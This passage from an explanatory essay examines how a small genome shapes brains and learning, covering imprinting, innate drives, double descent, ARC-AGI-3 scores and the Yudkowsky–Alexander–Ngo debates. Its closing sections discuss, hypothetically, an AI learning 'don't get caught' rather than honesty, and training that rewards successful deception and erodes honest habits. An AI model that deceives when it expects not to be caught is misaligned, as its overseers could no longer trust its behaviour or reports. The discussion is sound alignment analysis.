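where xᵢ is the activity of a learned neuron, wᵢ is its influence and η sets the speed of learning. The brain's own rule may be more complicated. Suppose a child has one neuron for the neighbour's dog and another for the street, both with no influence at first, and η is ½. The dog barks loudly while the child is in the street. An innate circuit produces a startle, so the signal is 1, the prediction was 0, and both influences rise to 0.5. The next day the child walks down the street without meeting the dog, and nothing happens. The prediction was 0.5 and the signal is 0, so the street's influence falls to 0.25, while the dog's stays at 0.5 because its neuron was inactive. If such days alternate, the dog's influence approaches 1 and the street's approaches 0.

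After that, seeing the dog, or just thinking of it, produces a prediction of fright before any bark. The steering part can respond by raising the child's heart rate. The genome had to specify the startle circuit, the learning rule and where the prediction arrives, but not which neurons would come to represent the dog, because learning links those neurons to the prediction through their correlation with the startle.

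Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, one of which estimates how rewarding a thought is overall. Marblestone offers two pieces of supporting evidence. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which carry training signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre, as expected if many predictors were learning different things. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches an older tutor's song, so the reward depends on a learned memory as well as on innate circuits. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Together, these findings show that brains can use specialised and partly learned training signals. They don't show that human pride or shame works this way, and Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated.

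Turner's conclusion would hold even if the cortex had a good deal of innate structure, because the genome still could not locate a concept unless that concept formed in a predictable place.

### How a chick comes to follow one hen

In filial imprinting, a newly hatched chick soon becomes attached to its mother and follows her. One participant in the discussion of *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* used this to illustrate "proxy matching", in which a crude innate detector stands in for a concept until the animal has learned it.

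1. The chick hatches with a circuit that responds to something like a large moving object that stays nearby. It doesn't need a picture of a hen.
2. Around a nest, the object that meets this description is nearly always the mother, so the chick stays close to her.
3. While it does so, the learning part of its brain collects detailed information about her.
4. The learned recognition gradually takes over from the crude detector. The chick then follows this particular hen and ignores other large moving things.

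No genome, however large, could specify the appearance of the particular hen a chick learns to recognize, because which hen that is depends on the chick's surroundings. The innate preference needs to work only for a short period, and to be just accurate enough to exclude the other objects a chick is likely to meet.

Imprinting errors support this account. During the early period, the detector responds to anything that meets its criteria, and young birds have become attached to humans and even to gliders. Birds with an innate picture of a hen would not make these mistakes.

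Turner replied that imprinting relies on what the chick can see, and neither side had disputed the genome's access to the senses. The dog example also relies on the senses, since it starts from a loud noise. The two sides mostly agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether it counts as the genome reaching the concept. The genome produces an attachment to the mother, but it does so through her usual appearance and only under normal conditions.

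The crude detector could produce the attachment in two ways. It might help the brain single out the concept "mother", which then guides the chick's decisions directly. Or it might just trigger a reward when the chick is near her, and the chick then forms the concept because it helps predict the reward. Either way, the chick would follow a hen. The participant who distinguished these mechanisms expected brains to use both.

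The researcher who proposed proxy matching also applied it to human relationships. Evolution favoured avoiding sex with close relatives, but relatedness isn't visible. Familiarity in early childhood is a workable substitute, since children usually grow up with their siblings. People tend not to feel attracted to those they grew up with, a tendency called the Westermarck effect. As the account predicts, siblings raised apart can lack this inhibition.

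### What the genome spends its information on

If the learning part is a general machine and the steering part is full of particular instructions, the genome should devote much of its brain-building information to steering. Marblestone argues that it does. He writes that AI researchers have made great progress on network structure and learning rules but have paid much less attention to training signals, the area where he thinks the most evolutionary innovation occurred. A reward for surviving or reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so animals evolved intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration. Beavers may also have rewards for picking up sticks. Such a reward function can be much more compact than the behaviour it leads to, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a champion's skill.

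*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not been through peer review, presents the most direct evidence. It draws on recent atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons into thousands of types by which genes are active in them. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but they repeat largely the same types from one area to another. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, where most small clusters of cells have types of their own. The number of types grows much more slowly than the number of neurons in the learning regions, and faster in the steering regions.

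Chen and Macosko explain this by what each region does. A larger cortex can store more with the same kinds of cell, which may be why the human cortex could double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years. Every innate behaviour, by contrast, has its own requirements. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in a precise order and in coordination with breathing. Some cell groups also correspond to particular drives, and researchers have produced thirst, itching and nausea in rodents by stimulating these groups.

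The number of cell types is only a rough guide to how much information the genome devotes to a region. Specifying how types connect takes more information than defining them, since a few surface markers in combination can distinguish many types. With 5,000 types, a table of which types connect to which would take 5,000² = 25 million bits, or about 3 megabytes, at one bit per pair. That would fit within the functional part of the genome but use a large share of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabyte guess for brain wiring. Much of the variety in cell types also serves bodily functions such as breathing and temperature control. The atlases therefore support the idea that the genome specifies the steering regions in more detail than the cortex, but they can't show how much of that detail consists of rewards.

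### How detailed can innate knowledge be?

Some innate knowledge is too specific to describe as a simple reward. Mice run from an expanding shadow without first learning that birds attack them, rats fear the smell of foxes, and each species of deer mouse digs its own style of burrow. These cases refute the idea that evolution supplies only a learning algorithm and a few basic pleasures. They are still compatible with Turner's argument, because none of them requires the genome to locate a learned concept. Shadows and smells reach the brain along paths that the genome specifies, and digging uses muscles whose nerves it also specifies.

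Claims about innate social knowledge are a harder test. Yudkowsky cites the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. In a typical version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule might be "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people do badly, but they do much better when a rule with the same logical form concerns cheating, such as "if someone is drinking beer, they must be over 18". Yudkowsky gives the conventional explanation, that humans have built-in cheater detectors. If so, the genome has some influence on a fairly abstract kind of thought. But people also have far more practice with social rules than with letters and numbers, so the result doesn't show whether the detector is innate or learned.

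Other seemingly innate tendencies turned out to depend on experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A participant in the discussion of Turner's article quoted a 1966 study by Segall and colleagues, which found that American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not experience the illusion. One explanation is that the illusion comes from growing up among rooms and buildings with square corners. The same participant reported that newer research suggests the visual system draws attention to the shapes of spiders and snakes, which makes people more likely to learn to fear them, but the fear itself is not innate. Such an attention bias is an innate prior, and would probably take less information to specify than a complete fear of snakes.

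### Empathy from existing parts

Yudkowsky has suggested how a small genome could produce empathy. Human ancestors already needed to predict what others would do, and he thinks they did so by running their own brains in a special mode that imitated someone else's. An animal with this ability can learn what others like by noticing what it feels in that mode. One more simple circuit could make it actually feel some of what it imagines the other feeling, so that it winces when someone else drops a rock on their foot. Individuals who respond this way do more favours and build up goodwill. The genome would have to encode only the extra circuit, because the complex machinery for imitating other minds already existed.

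This account is conjecture. When Alexander asked how genes build such a tendency, Yudkowsky answered that nobody could yet say how empathy arises from the genetic rules for wiring a brain. The proposer of proxy matching suggested a rival idea, that innate circuits detect other people's emotions from their faces, voices and pupils, and that these signals train the learned concept of what someone else is feeling. On that account, imagining another mind develops from detecting emotions. The two mechanisms could also work together.

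Yudkowsky cautions that a tendency can depend on experience and still need a lot of innate machinery. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. This takes more genetic information than growing thick fur in all weather, because the genes must also specify a way to sense the cold and a link from that sensor to fur growth. He thinks upbringing similarly assembles children's morality from innate parts, so an animal without those parts would not become moral from the same upbringing.

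The number of innate parts is unknown. One participant in an online debate about AI risk guessed that human values require at most 1,000 innate items, and probably fewer than 100, each about as complex as a very fuzzy face detector. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner and Pope's ideas, guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. The commenter supported this only by comparing some 25,000 genes with 100 trillion synapses.

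The first guess is compatible with the size of the genome. A thousand items at a kilobyte each would take one megabyte, about an eighth of the 7.5 megabyte guess. But at 5 bits per generation, a megabyte would take 1.6 million generations to evolve, eight times as many as have passed since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. So most of the items would have to be older than humans, which is plausible for hunger, fear and attachment to parents, but less so for whatever is distinctive about human morality.

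### How drives extend to new things

An innate trigger responds to anything that matches it, including things that did not exist when it evolved. For example, sweet food nearly always contained sugar for most of human history, so a liking for sweetness led people to energy. Artificial sweeteners activate the same taste receptors but provide few or no calories. Knowing this does not make a diet drink taste less sweet, because the taste depends on the receptors, not the drinker's beliefs.

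Chen and Macosko list processed sugar, addictive drugs and social media among the modern products that exploit innate drives in this way. Animals make similar mistakes when their environment changes. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants come up earlier, but the caribou still set out at the same time of year.

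Learned concepts also extend drives. Laughter may begin with an innate circuit that responds to slight signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling, and researchers have found such circuits in rats. Marblestone describes how a Thought Assessor could learn to predict this response from increasingly abstract situations, until an adult laughs at a joke that involves no physical danger. He also describes feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. His steering circuits have no concept of a scientist, but they can respond to a prediction based on his learned concepts.

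The two kinds of extension often combine. Someone who enjoys a diet drink may come to want one at the sight of the can, although no innate circuit responds to its logo. The sweetener activates a trigger that evolved for sugar, and learning attaches the resulting desire to the can. Most people have much the same triggers, but what they learn to associate with them depends on their experience.

Drives can also survive large changes in the concepts they are attached to. A child who loves a dog usually still loves it after learning that animals are made of cells. Turner thinks it unlikely that the genome contains special instructions for handling such discoveries. Another participant in the discussion suggested that people have many overlapping ways of thinking about the same thing, and that their values attach to several of these long before they hear about cells. On this view, learning about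 cells adds another way of thinking about the dog without replacing the older ones or the feelings attached to them.

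## Did the small genome make humans general learners?

People learn to fly aircraft and prove theorems, although their distant ancestors did neither. Some researchers think the small genome helps explain this. Parents can't pass on what they know through their genes, so each child needs a brain that can learn it again, and such a brain may also be able to learn things no ancestor knew. Engineers can copy a trained network's knowledge by copying its weights, so artificial networks may face less pressure to become general learners.

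### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo made this argument in September 2021, in an online conversation in which Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Because of the genomic bottleneck, he wrote, each person "has to rederive all the knowledge about the world that their parents already had". With a looser bottleneck, people would have been "significantly less capable of performing novel tasks". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

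1. The genome can't hold most of what the parents learned.
2. Each child therefore has to learn it again from experience.
3. Over many generations, selection favoured brains that were good at learning.
4. The same ability lets people learn things their ancestors never encountered.
5. A trained network keeps its knowledge in its weights, so it faces less of this pressure.

Yudkowsky agreed and later called the bottleneck a valid reason why humans generalize. Ngo used the argument to support a hopeful view of AI. He thought the bottleneck had made humans more "agentic", meaning better at pursuing their own goals over long periods. Human ancestors also had to survive in a harsh world and compete for power within their tribes. An AI trained to do mathematics or science would have none of this history, so it might understand the world better than people do and still be much less inclined to take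 it over. Yudkowsky accepted the differences but doubted that an AI capable enough to be really useful would stay so passive.

In the comments under the published conversation, Ngo explained that he meant several obstacles together: it is hard to get information from the parents' brains into the genome, it is hard to get it from the genome into the child's brain, and a large genome has disadvantages. He said his claim would be false if parents pass on so little knowledge through the genome mainly because passing on more would not be very useful. He thought this unlikely but not impossible.

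Zador raises a similar idea in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, asking of the genome's limited capacity, "What if it's a feature, not a bug?" The article suggests that animals may learn quickly because the genome's limits force them to adapt, but says this is hard to demonstrate because nobody can repeat billions of years of evolution in a laboratory. In 2026, Hamidi and colleagues still described the bottleneck's role in general intelligence as something researchers had theorized.

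Zador proposed in 2019 that the rules encoded in the genome might work in more situations because they had to be short, whereas Ngo's argument is about the knowledge that doesn't fit in the genome. Either could be right without the other. A spider might inherit short, general rules for building webs and never need to learn anything about it, while another animal might need long, complicated inherited instructions to learn well.

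### Why relearning is not enough

Other mammals have the same bottleneck. The mouse genome has about 2.7 billion base pairs, compared with about 3 billion in humans. A naive list of the mouse brain's wiring would take an estimated 10 terabytes, about 15,000 times what that genome can hold. Each mouse also has to learn its surroundings afresh, but mice don't learn to design machines as humans do. A small genome therefore can't be enough to produce a general learner.

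Something other than the bottleneck must explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because the chimpanzee genome is almost the same size as the human genome and is also far too small to list the brain's wiring. The mismatch between genome and wiring may still be larger in humans. Zador's colleague Alexei Koulakov, quoted by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, puts it at about 400,000-fold for the cortex alone. But elephants and sperm whales have larger brains than humans, with genomes of broadly similar size. This comparison isn't decisive, because brain size is only a rough guide to how much information the wiring contains.

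The weakest part of Ngo's argument is the step from relearning to general learning. A young songbird has to learn its song from an older tutor, and a chick has to learn what its own mother looks like. The genome can't supply this knowledge, but the ability to acquire it doesn't help the bird learn anything else. If every generation has to learn the same few kinds of thing, a few specialised learning mechanisms are enough.

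General learning is more useful when the things worth knowing keep changing. Suppose a skill takes 1,000 bits of genetic information to specify. At 5 bits per generation, selection would need 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, to make it innate, even if it did nothing else. If the best tools or the available prey change every 1,000 years, the innate version will always be out of date, while a child can learn the current version in a few years. If conditions stay the same for long enough, the skill can become innate, as walking did in deer. On this explanation, humans became general learners because their conditions changed faster than selection could respond, and the size of the genome hardly matters, since spare room in it would not make selection any faster.

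Social learning may also have contributed. Culture passes knowledge from one generation to the next outside the genome, and the more the adults know, the more a child gains from being a good learner. But social learning can make individual cleverness less necessary. One commenter thought it possible that humans are specialists in imitation and were less clever than Neanderthals, but admitted knowing little about the subject.

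Another possibility is that humans have more of the tissue that all mammals learn with. The cortex repeats much the same cell types from one area to the next, so enlarging it may require few genetic changes. A larger cortex could then have made humans more general learners with no increase in the pressure to relearn.

Yudkowsky gave his own account later in the 2021 conversation. Early humans may first have become cleverer because skilfully made handaxes attracted mates. At some point, intelligence became useful mainly for outwitting other humans, which required modelling their minds. People could then use the same ability to model their own minds. He thought this self-reflection had made human intelligence much more general, even though people still lived on the same savannah and selection still favoured only reproduction.

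Yudkowsky pointed out that our ancestors gained no fitness from building nuclear power stations, but the genes that helped them make handaxes and scheme against each other also let their descendants build reactors. Ngo replied that this happens only when each generation has to learn new goals, which he attributed to the bottleneck. Yudkowsky did not follow the point, and they moved on without fully comparing their explanations.

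The two accounts are compatible. Rivals who learn new tricks within their lifetimes are a good example of changing conditions, and natural selection would be too slow to produce a defense against each one. Neither man offered evidence of how much the bottleneck contributed. Ngo's claim about a looser bottleneck is especially hard to test because no known animal genetically inherits what its parents learned.

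### Too few genes for specialised modules?

Psychologists disagree about how much of the human mind consists of modules, parts specialised for particular problems such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. If the genome is too small to specify many modules, most human abilities would have to come from general learning.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in 2000 that humans have a "gene shortage", with too few genes to specify many specialised modules. Humans have only about one protein-coding gene for every 5 billion synapses.

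The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that genes act in combination, rather than each building a separate piece of the brain, and that the body reuses the same gene in many places. A thousand genes can form about 166 million different sets of three, so the number of genes is a poor guide to how many structures they can build.

Marcus's reply is right about the number of genes, but new combinations still take up room in the genome, because each new use of a gene requires some DNA to switch it on in the right cells at the right time. The argument can therefore be restated in terms of information. If the 7.5 megabytes that Yudkowsky guessed for brain wiring were divided among 1,000 modules, each would get 7.5 kilobytes, about a few pages of text. That could be enough for a module made largely from parts it shares with others.

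For modules that only humans have, time is a tighter limit than space in the genome. At 5 bits per generation, selection needs 12,000 generations to add a 7.5-kilobyte module, so the 200,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees were enough for about 17, if selection changed nothing else in the body. At the hypothetical rate of 600 bits per generation, there would have been time for 2,000 new modules. Modifying an old module would take less information than building a new one. The gene-shortage argument therefore fails as a general objection to modules. A version based on time counts somewhat against the idea that humans evolved many entirely new modules, but only if selection was as slow as the lower estimates suggest.

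Yudkowsky's position combines general learning with a good deal of innate structure. In the conversation with Ngo, he recalls once pointing out that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". People design cars using brain regions that evolved for other purposes. But in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, he cites evidence that humans have an innate module for detecting cheats, and says that whatever makes cheating easier to think about must fit into the 7.5 megabytes.

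### What the card task can show

His evidence is the Wason selection task, a card puzzle that people find easier when the rule concerns cheating. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) give a typical abstract version in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The rule is that every card with an odd number on one side has an uppercase letter on the other, and the four cards show 7, an even number, D and d. The right cards to turn over are 7 and d, because only an odd number paired with a lowercase letter would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose this pair, and a typical wrong answer is 7 and D.

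People do better with "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where the cards to check are "blood" and "no gloves". Up to 75% of people get some versions of the task right, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Leda Cosmides and the Wason Selection Task*. Cosmides, a psychologist, argued in her 1985 doctoral thesis that people find these versions easier because they involve detecting someone who cheats on a social contract, not just because they are concrete or familiar. She thought people evolved this ability because cooperation can last only if cooperators can identify cheaters.

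Cosmides and her colleague John Tooby tried to rule out familiarity as the explanation by testing people on everyday rules that involve no cheating, such as "If a person goes to Boston, then he takes the subway". People did badly on these too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's conversation with Alexander replied that the comparison was unfair, because anyone who hears that a rule concerns alcohol and people under 18 can guess the rule, but nobody could guess the one about Boston. The commenter proposed a guessable rule that involved no cheating, about keeping one's hand off a hot stove, and tried it on an OpenAI language model, text-davinci-003. The model solved the stove version in nine of ten attempts but never solved a standard version of the task in ten attempts.

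Abe and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same kind. They gave nine language models 80 problems about duties and prohibitions and 80 about arbitrary pairings. Every model did better on the first set. Without worked examples in the prompt, the advantage ranged from 5 percentage points for the smallest model to 45 for one of the models trained to reason. Like people, the models also tended to pick the cards that the rule mentioned, even when a "not" in the rule made those cards the wrong choice. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) had already found that models did better on realistic versions of the task than on arbitrary ones.

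These models have no built-in cheater detector, so learning from text is enough to produce the pattern. But people wrote the text, and if humans do have an innate detector, it could have influenced their writing and, through it, the models. Many of the rules also concern safety or duty, which need not involve cheating. The critique *A cheater-detection module* accepts that the evolutionary case for such a module is plausible but finds no direct evidence of the module in the selection task.

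### Simple rules without a small genome

A commenter on the 2021 conversation disputed the link between a small genome and general rules. Much of the genome is junk DNA, so evolution already has more DNA available than it uses. The commenter argued that natural selection and gradient descent will both find compact solutions even when they have many more parameters than they need.

Suppose a genome consists of ten on/off switches, and two designs for an animal work equally well. Design A needs three switches set in particular positions and works whatever the other seven are, so 2⁷ = 128 genomes produce it. Design B needs eight set in particular positions, so only 2² = 4 genomes produce it. A random search will find A 32 times as often as B. If we picture all possible genomes as a landscape, with better ones higher up, A is a broad peak and B is a narrow one.

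Mutation increases A's advantage. If each switch has a 1% chance of flipping in every generation, and any change to a switch that the design needs is fatal, 97% of A's offspring and 92% of B's survive. Starting from equal numbers, A's descendants would outnumber B's by about 12 to 1 after 50 generations. Similarly, a neural network solution that depends on only a few weights leaves the rest free to vary, so training has more ways of reaching it.

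The commenter called this a quick sketch. It explains why a search would end up with the simpler of two equally good solutions, but the complicated one is sometimes better. If design B left 10% more offspring than A before mutation, it would win despite its greater losses. A search with spare room can keep a complicated solution that works slightly better, just as language models with spare capacity memorise random sequences, but a small genome rules out such a solution however well it works.

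The broad-peak argument therefore weakens Zador's proposal, since general rules can arise without a bottleneck, but a bottleneck may still help. The argument has little bearing on Ngo's claim, because a child who inherited the parents' knowledge would have less need to learn it, even if a very large genome contained only simple rules.

### Frank's case for larger systems

In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) argues that larger systems generalize better. He treats natural selection as a learning algorithm. The connections through which genes switch one another on and off correspond to a neural network's weights, past environments to its training data, and new environments to the test. An animal whose ancestors met rattlesnakes might inherit a response to the exact outline of a rattlesnake or to snakes in general. Frank predicts that the general response is more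 likely when the system producing it has more adjustable parts.

He bases this on double descent, a discovery in machine learning. As a model gets more adjustable numbers, or parameters, its error on new examples first falls because it can capture more of the real pattern. The error then rises, peaking when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Only one solution fits at that point, and it reproduces all the random noise in the data. With still more parameters, many solutions fit equally well, training tends to find a smooth one, and the error falls again.

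A simple case shows where the peak comes from. A program learns from 20 noisy examples to predict a quantity by multiplying each of p inputs by a weight and adding the results. Where many sets of weights fit perfectly, it takes the set with the smallest weights. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the average error caused by fitting the noise, as a multiple of the noise itself, is

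p / (19 − p) when p is below 19, and 20 / (p − 21) when p is above 21.

| Adjustable weights | Error from fitting the noise |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 18 |
| 22 | 20 |
| 40 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.11 |

This is only part of the total error. With 200 weights and 20 examples, the program also misses most of the real pattern, because small weights are a poor guess when any input might matter. Large networks do well in practice because the smooth solutions that training tends to find suit many real problems.

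Frank gives three reasons for the second fall. Simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible settings, which is close to the broad-peak argument. Spare parameters let a system separate noise from pattern. They also spread its mistakes over many small mismatches, so a new environment is less likely to expose one large weakness. He predicts that yeast will generalize better than bacteria, multicellular organisms better than either, and old genetic circuits better than recent ones.

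His paper is theoretical and presents no new data. Its main evidence comes from artificial networks, and the first of his reasons relies on results about gradient-based learning. Natural selection may not have the same tendency towards smooth solutions. The theory also does little to explain why humans differ from other mammals, whose systems of gene control are probably of similar complexity.

Frank attributes generalization to large systems, and Zador attributes it to a small genome. These explanations may be compatible, because a genome can have far more adjustable parts than past environments required and still be tiny beside the brain it builds. Its rules for development might then generalize for Frank's reasons, even though the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Experiments with artificial genomes haven't settled whether the bottleneck itself helps, because compression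 improved transfer to new tasks in some tests and not in others.

### Are language models collections of shallow patterns?

If a tight bottleneck encourages general solutions, a network trained without one might rely on narrow solutions. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns" and said this was very unlike how natural selection built humans. He proposed testing for shallow learning by giving a model a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails.

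Yudkowsky and Soares develop this idea in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Natural selection had to encode each new feature of the brain in a handful of genes, while gradient descent can store huge numbers of patterns directly. They add that a language model can do only a limited number of sequential steps per token. Llama 3.1 405B does roughly 500, with about four in each of its 126 layers. Their "wild guess" is that the model is mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, with a lot of overlap and coherence between them, and some deeper structures.

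The limit on steps comes from the number of layers, so a network with as many layers would have the same limit even if its weights came from a tiny genome. A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, since each new token can build on the earlier ones. With a thousand tokens of reasoning, it can take up to about 500,000 steps.

The storage argument is more relevant, but a language model is trained on far more text than it can memorise, so it can't just be a record of that text. The patterns it learns could still be shallower than human concepts.

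Yudkowsky and Soares limit their guess to the publicly known models of 2024. In August 2025 they wrote that the newest models already seemed somewhat less shallow. They expected the remaining gap to close sooner or later, through steady improvement, better training in reasoning or a new design. They also suggest that natural selection can sometimes find deeper solutions because it tries different ways of building an organism, an advantage separate from having a small genome.

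### Scores on unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something close to what Yudkowsky proposed. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games. The score depends on how few actions the AI takes compared with the second-best of ten first-time human players. For each level it is

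(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores 1%, so it can't do well by trying everything.

| 2026 | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official | 30.2% |
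| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |

An April revision of the foundation's paper raised the best score at launch to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. None of these models got its weights from a small genome, so a network evidently doesn't need one to do fairly well on such puzzles. The September score is hard to reconcile with the view that language models in general have only shallow patterns, although Yudkowsky and Soares limited their guess to the models of 2024.

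The scores can't show whether a bottleneck would help, because the models also differ in size, training data, post-training and test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's two results show how much the conditions matter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes let the model solve all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level. The model's weights, and whatever general ability they contained, were the same in both tests.

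Some of the improvement may also come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, although there is no evidence that it trained the model on the actual test games. ARC Prize credited the score to better reasoning. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thought this pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of the same type.

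To isolate the effect of a bottleneck, researchers would have to train two networks of the same size on the same data, with the weights of one generated from a small code, and compare them on tasks new to both. The experiments with artificial genomes came close to this design, but mostly used networks thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

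## Do values trained into weights generalize differently from evolved drives?

Values, like abilities, have to generalize to new situations, including those where nobody could check a person's behavior. In a discussion with Yudkowsky about the goals of AI systems, Alexander began with an account psychologists give of how children learn not to steal. When parents punish a child for taking something, the child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". A few people learn only the second rule, but most develop at least some real aversion to stealing. Alexander asked whether an AI trained not to steal would learn only the second rule, and if so, why it would differ from most children.

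Punishment alone can't explain why most children learn the rule "don't steal" rather than "don't steal if you'd be caught." Parents punish only the thefts they discover, and both rules forbid those. The rules differ only on thefts that nobody would notice, and a child who steals a cookie unnoticed gets to keep it, which gives the second rule some support. Yudkowsky thinks children inherit whatever leads them to the first rule. When Alexander asked why gradient descent would not produce the same thing, Yudkowsky answered, "It's about the size of the information bottleneck."

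### Why most children learn not to steal

Yudkowsky argues that upbringing builds a conscience from inherited parts. As evidence, he cites the Soviet attempt to raise a new kind of human through education, which he says produced ordinary humans because it relied on responses that children don't have. This evidence is weak, since Soviet education was not a controlled experiment and the attempt could have failed for many other reasons.

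Alexander suggested that a child could learn never to steal without an inherited conscience. In his example, a five-year-old tries both "never steal" and "steal only when I won't get caught". Small children are bad at judging when they will be caught, so following the second rule keeps getting the child punished. The child settles on the first rule and never tests the second again, even after becoming much better at avoiding detection.

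An AI might become honest in the same way if training punished its first clumsy deceptions and it stopped attempting any. But developers often keep training a model as it becomes more capable. If the model still occasionally tried to deceive and now succeeded, training would reward the deception and could undo the habit of honesty.

Yudkowsky agreed that a child could learn some rules like this. It might learn never to press a red button, and never discover that pressing it is fine if one also presses a blue one. He thought stealing was different because humans surely have built-in tendencies concerning theft and detection. His specific evidence was the card puzzle about cheating, which doesn't show whether the ability to spot cheats is innate, so Alexander's explanation remains possible.

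They also discussed why evolution would produce real morality. Alexander suggested that an animal such as a bat is too stupid to make good use of an "unless I get caught" exception, so evolution made bats simply behave well, and humans still have similar machinery. Yudkowsky saw this as part of a general pattern. A mutation can easily make an animal dislike rotten food, but it can't easily give the animal knowledge of how rotten food affects its number of offspring. Evolution therefore builds in many local motives without the reasoning that connects them to reproduction. He added that humans arguably have an imperfect version of the exception, since children test what they can get away with.

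Alexander then asked whether an engineer could build an AI with the same structure as a brain, give it a child's experiences and have it learn "don't steal". Yudkowsky said no, because a child's experiences aren't in the right format for gradient descent. This doesn't fully answer the question, since a faithful copy of the brain's structure would presumably include the brain's learning rules, though nobody knows how to make such a copy.

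### The honesty argument

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to honesty in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has six steps:

1. Human ancestors did better if others saw them as honest and friendly.
2. They had to seem honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe.
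3. A small genome could not hold a complete guide to lying.
4. Genes that made people really care about honesty were a simple way to make them seem honest.
5. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need of a simple solution.
6. Training a network to seem honest should therefore not be expected to make it care about honesty as some people do.

The first step is plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares cite no study for it. The third follows from the size of the genome if the guide has to cover every situation. Measurements of how much networks can memorise support the fifth step's claim about storage. The second and fourth steps are conjectures about prehistory. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the role of the bottleneck with "we suspect" and write that people can only "guess at some of the factors" that gave humans their values.

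The weakest connection is between the third step and the fourth. The genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, but it could still produce people who lie selectively, in either of two ways that would fit through the bottleneck. It could specify the exception "unless nobody will find out", which would occupy only 125 bytes if it took 1,000 bits. Or it could specify a wish for status and a fear of punishment, and each person would learn when lying is safe.

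The second step is therefore essential. If human ancestors could not yet judge when a lie was safe, a simple aversion to lying would have served them better than either alternative. But that reason depends on their intelligence, not the size of their genome. It resembles Alexander's explanation of the five-year-old, extended over evolutionary time.

Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that "even most evolved organisms are not like humans in this regard". Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs to make way for their own. Lions have a genomic bottleneck too, so the bottleneck alone can't be enough to produce friendship or honesty.

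*Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, attributes human kindness to several circumstances that happened to coincide. Human ancestors needed allies outside the family, they could use their own brains to imagine what others felt, and they were not yet clever enough to handle relationships by explicit calculation. The page describes hypothetical aliens who were good at mathematics before they formed large groups. Evolution might have given them exact instincts about relatedness, so that they valued one individual for sharing 50% of their ancestry and another for sharing 12.5%, without developing any general goodwill.

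So their conclusion about AI depends less on the genome. Training also lacks the tribal setting and the bodies and brains that humans shared, so a network might not become honest in the way humans did even if a small code generated its weights. Observing a difference between human and AI honesty therefore would not show that the bottleneck caused it.

### Would training find the simple rule anyway?

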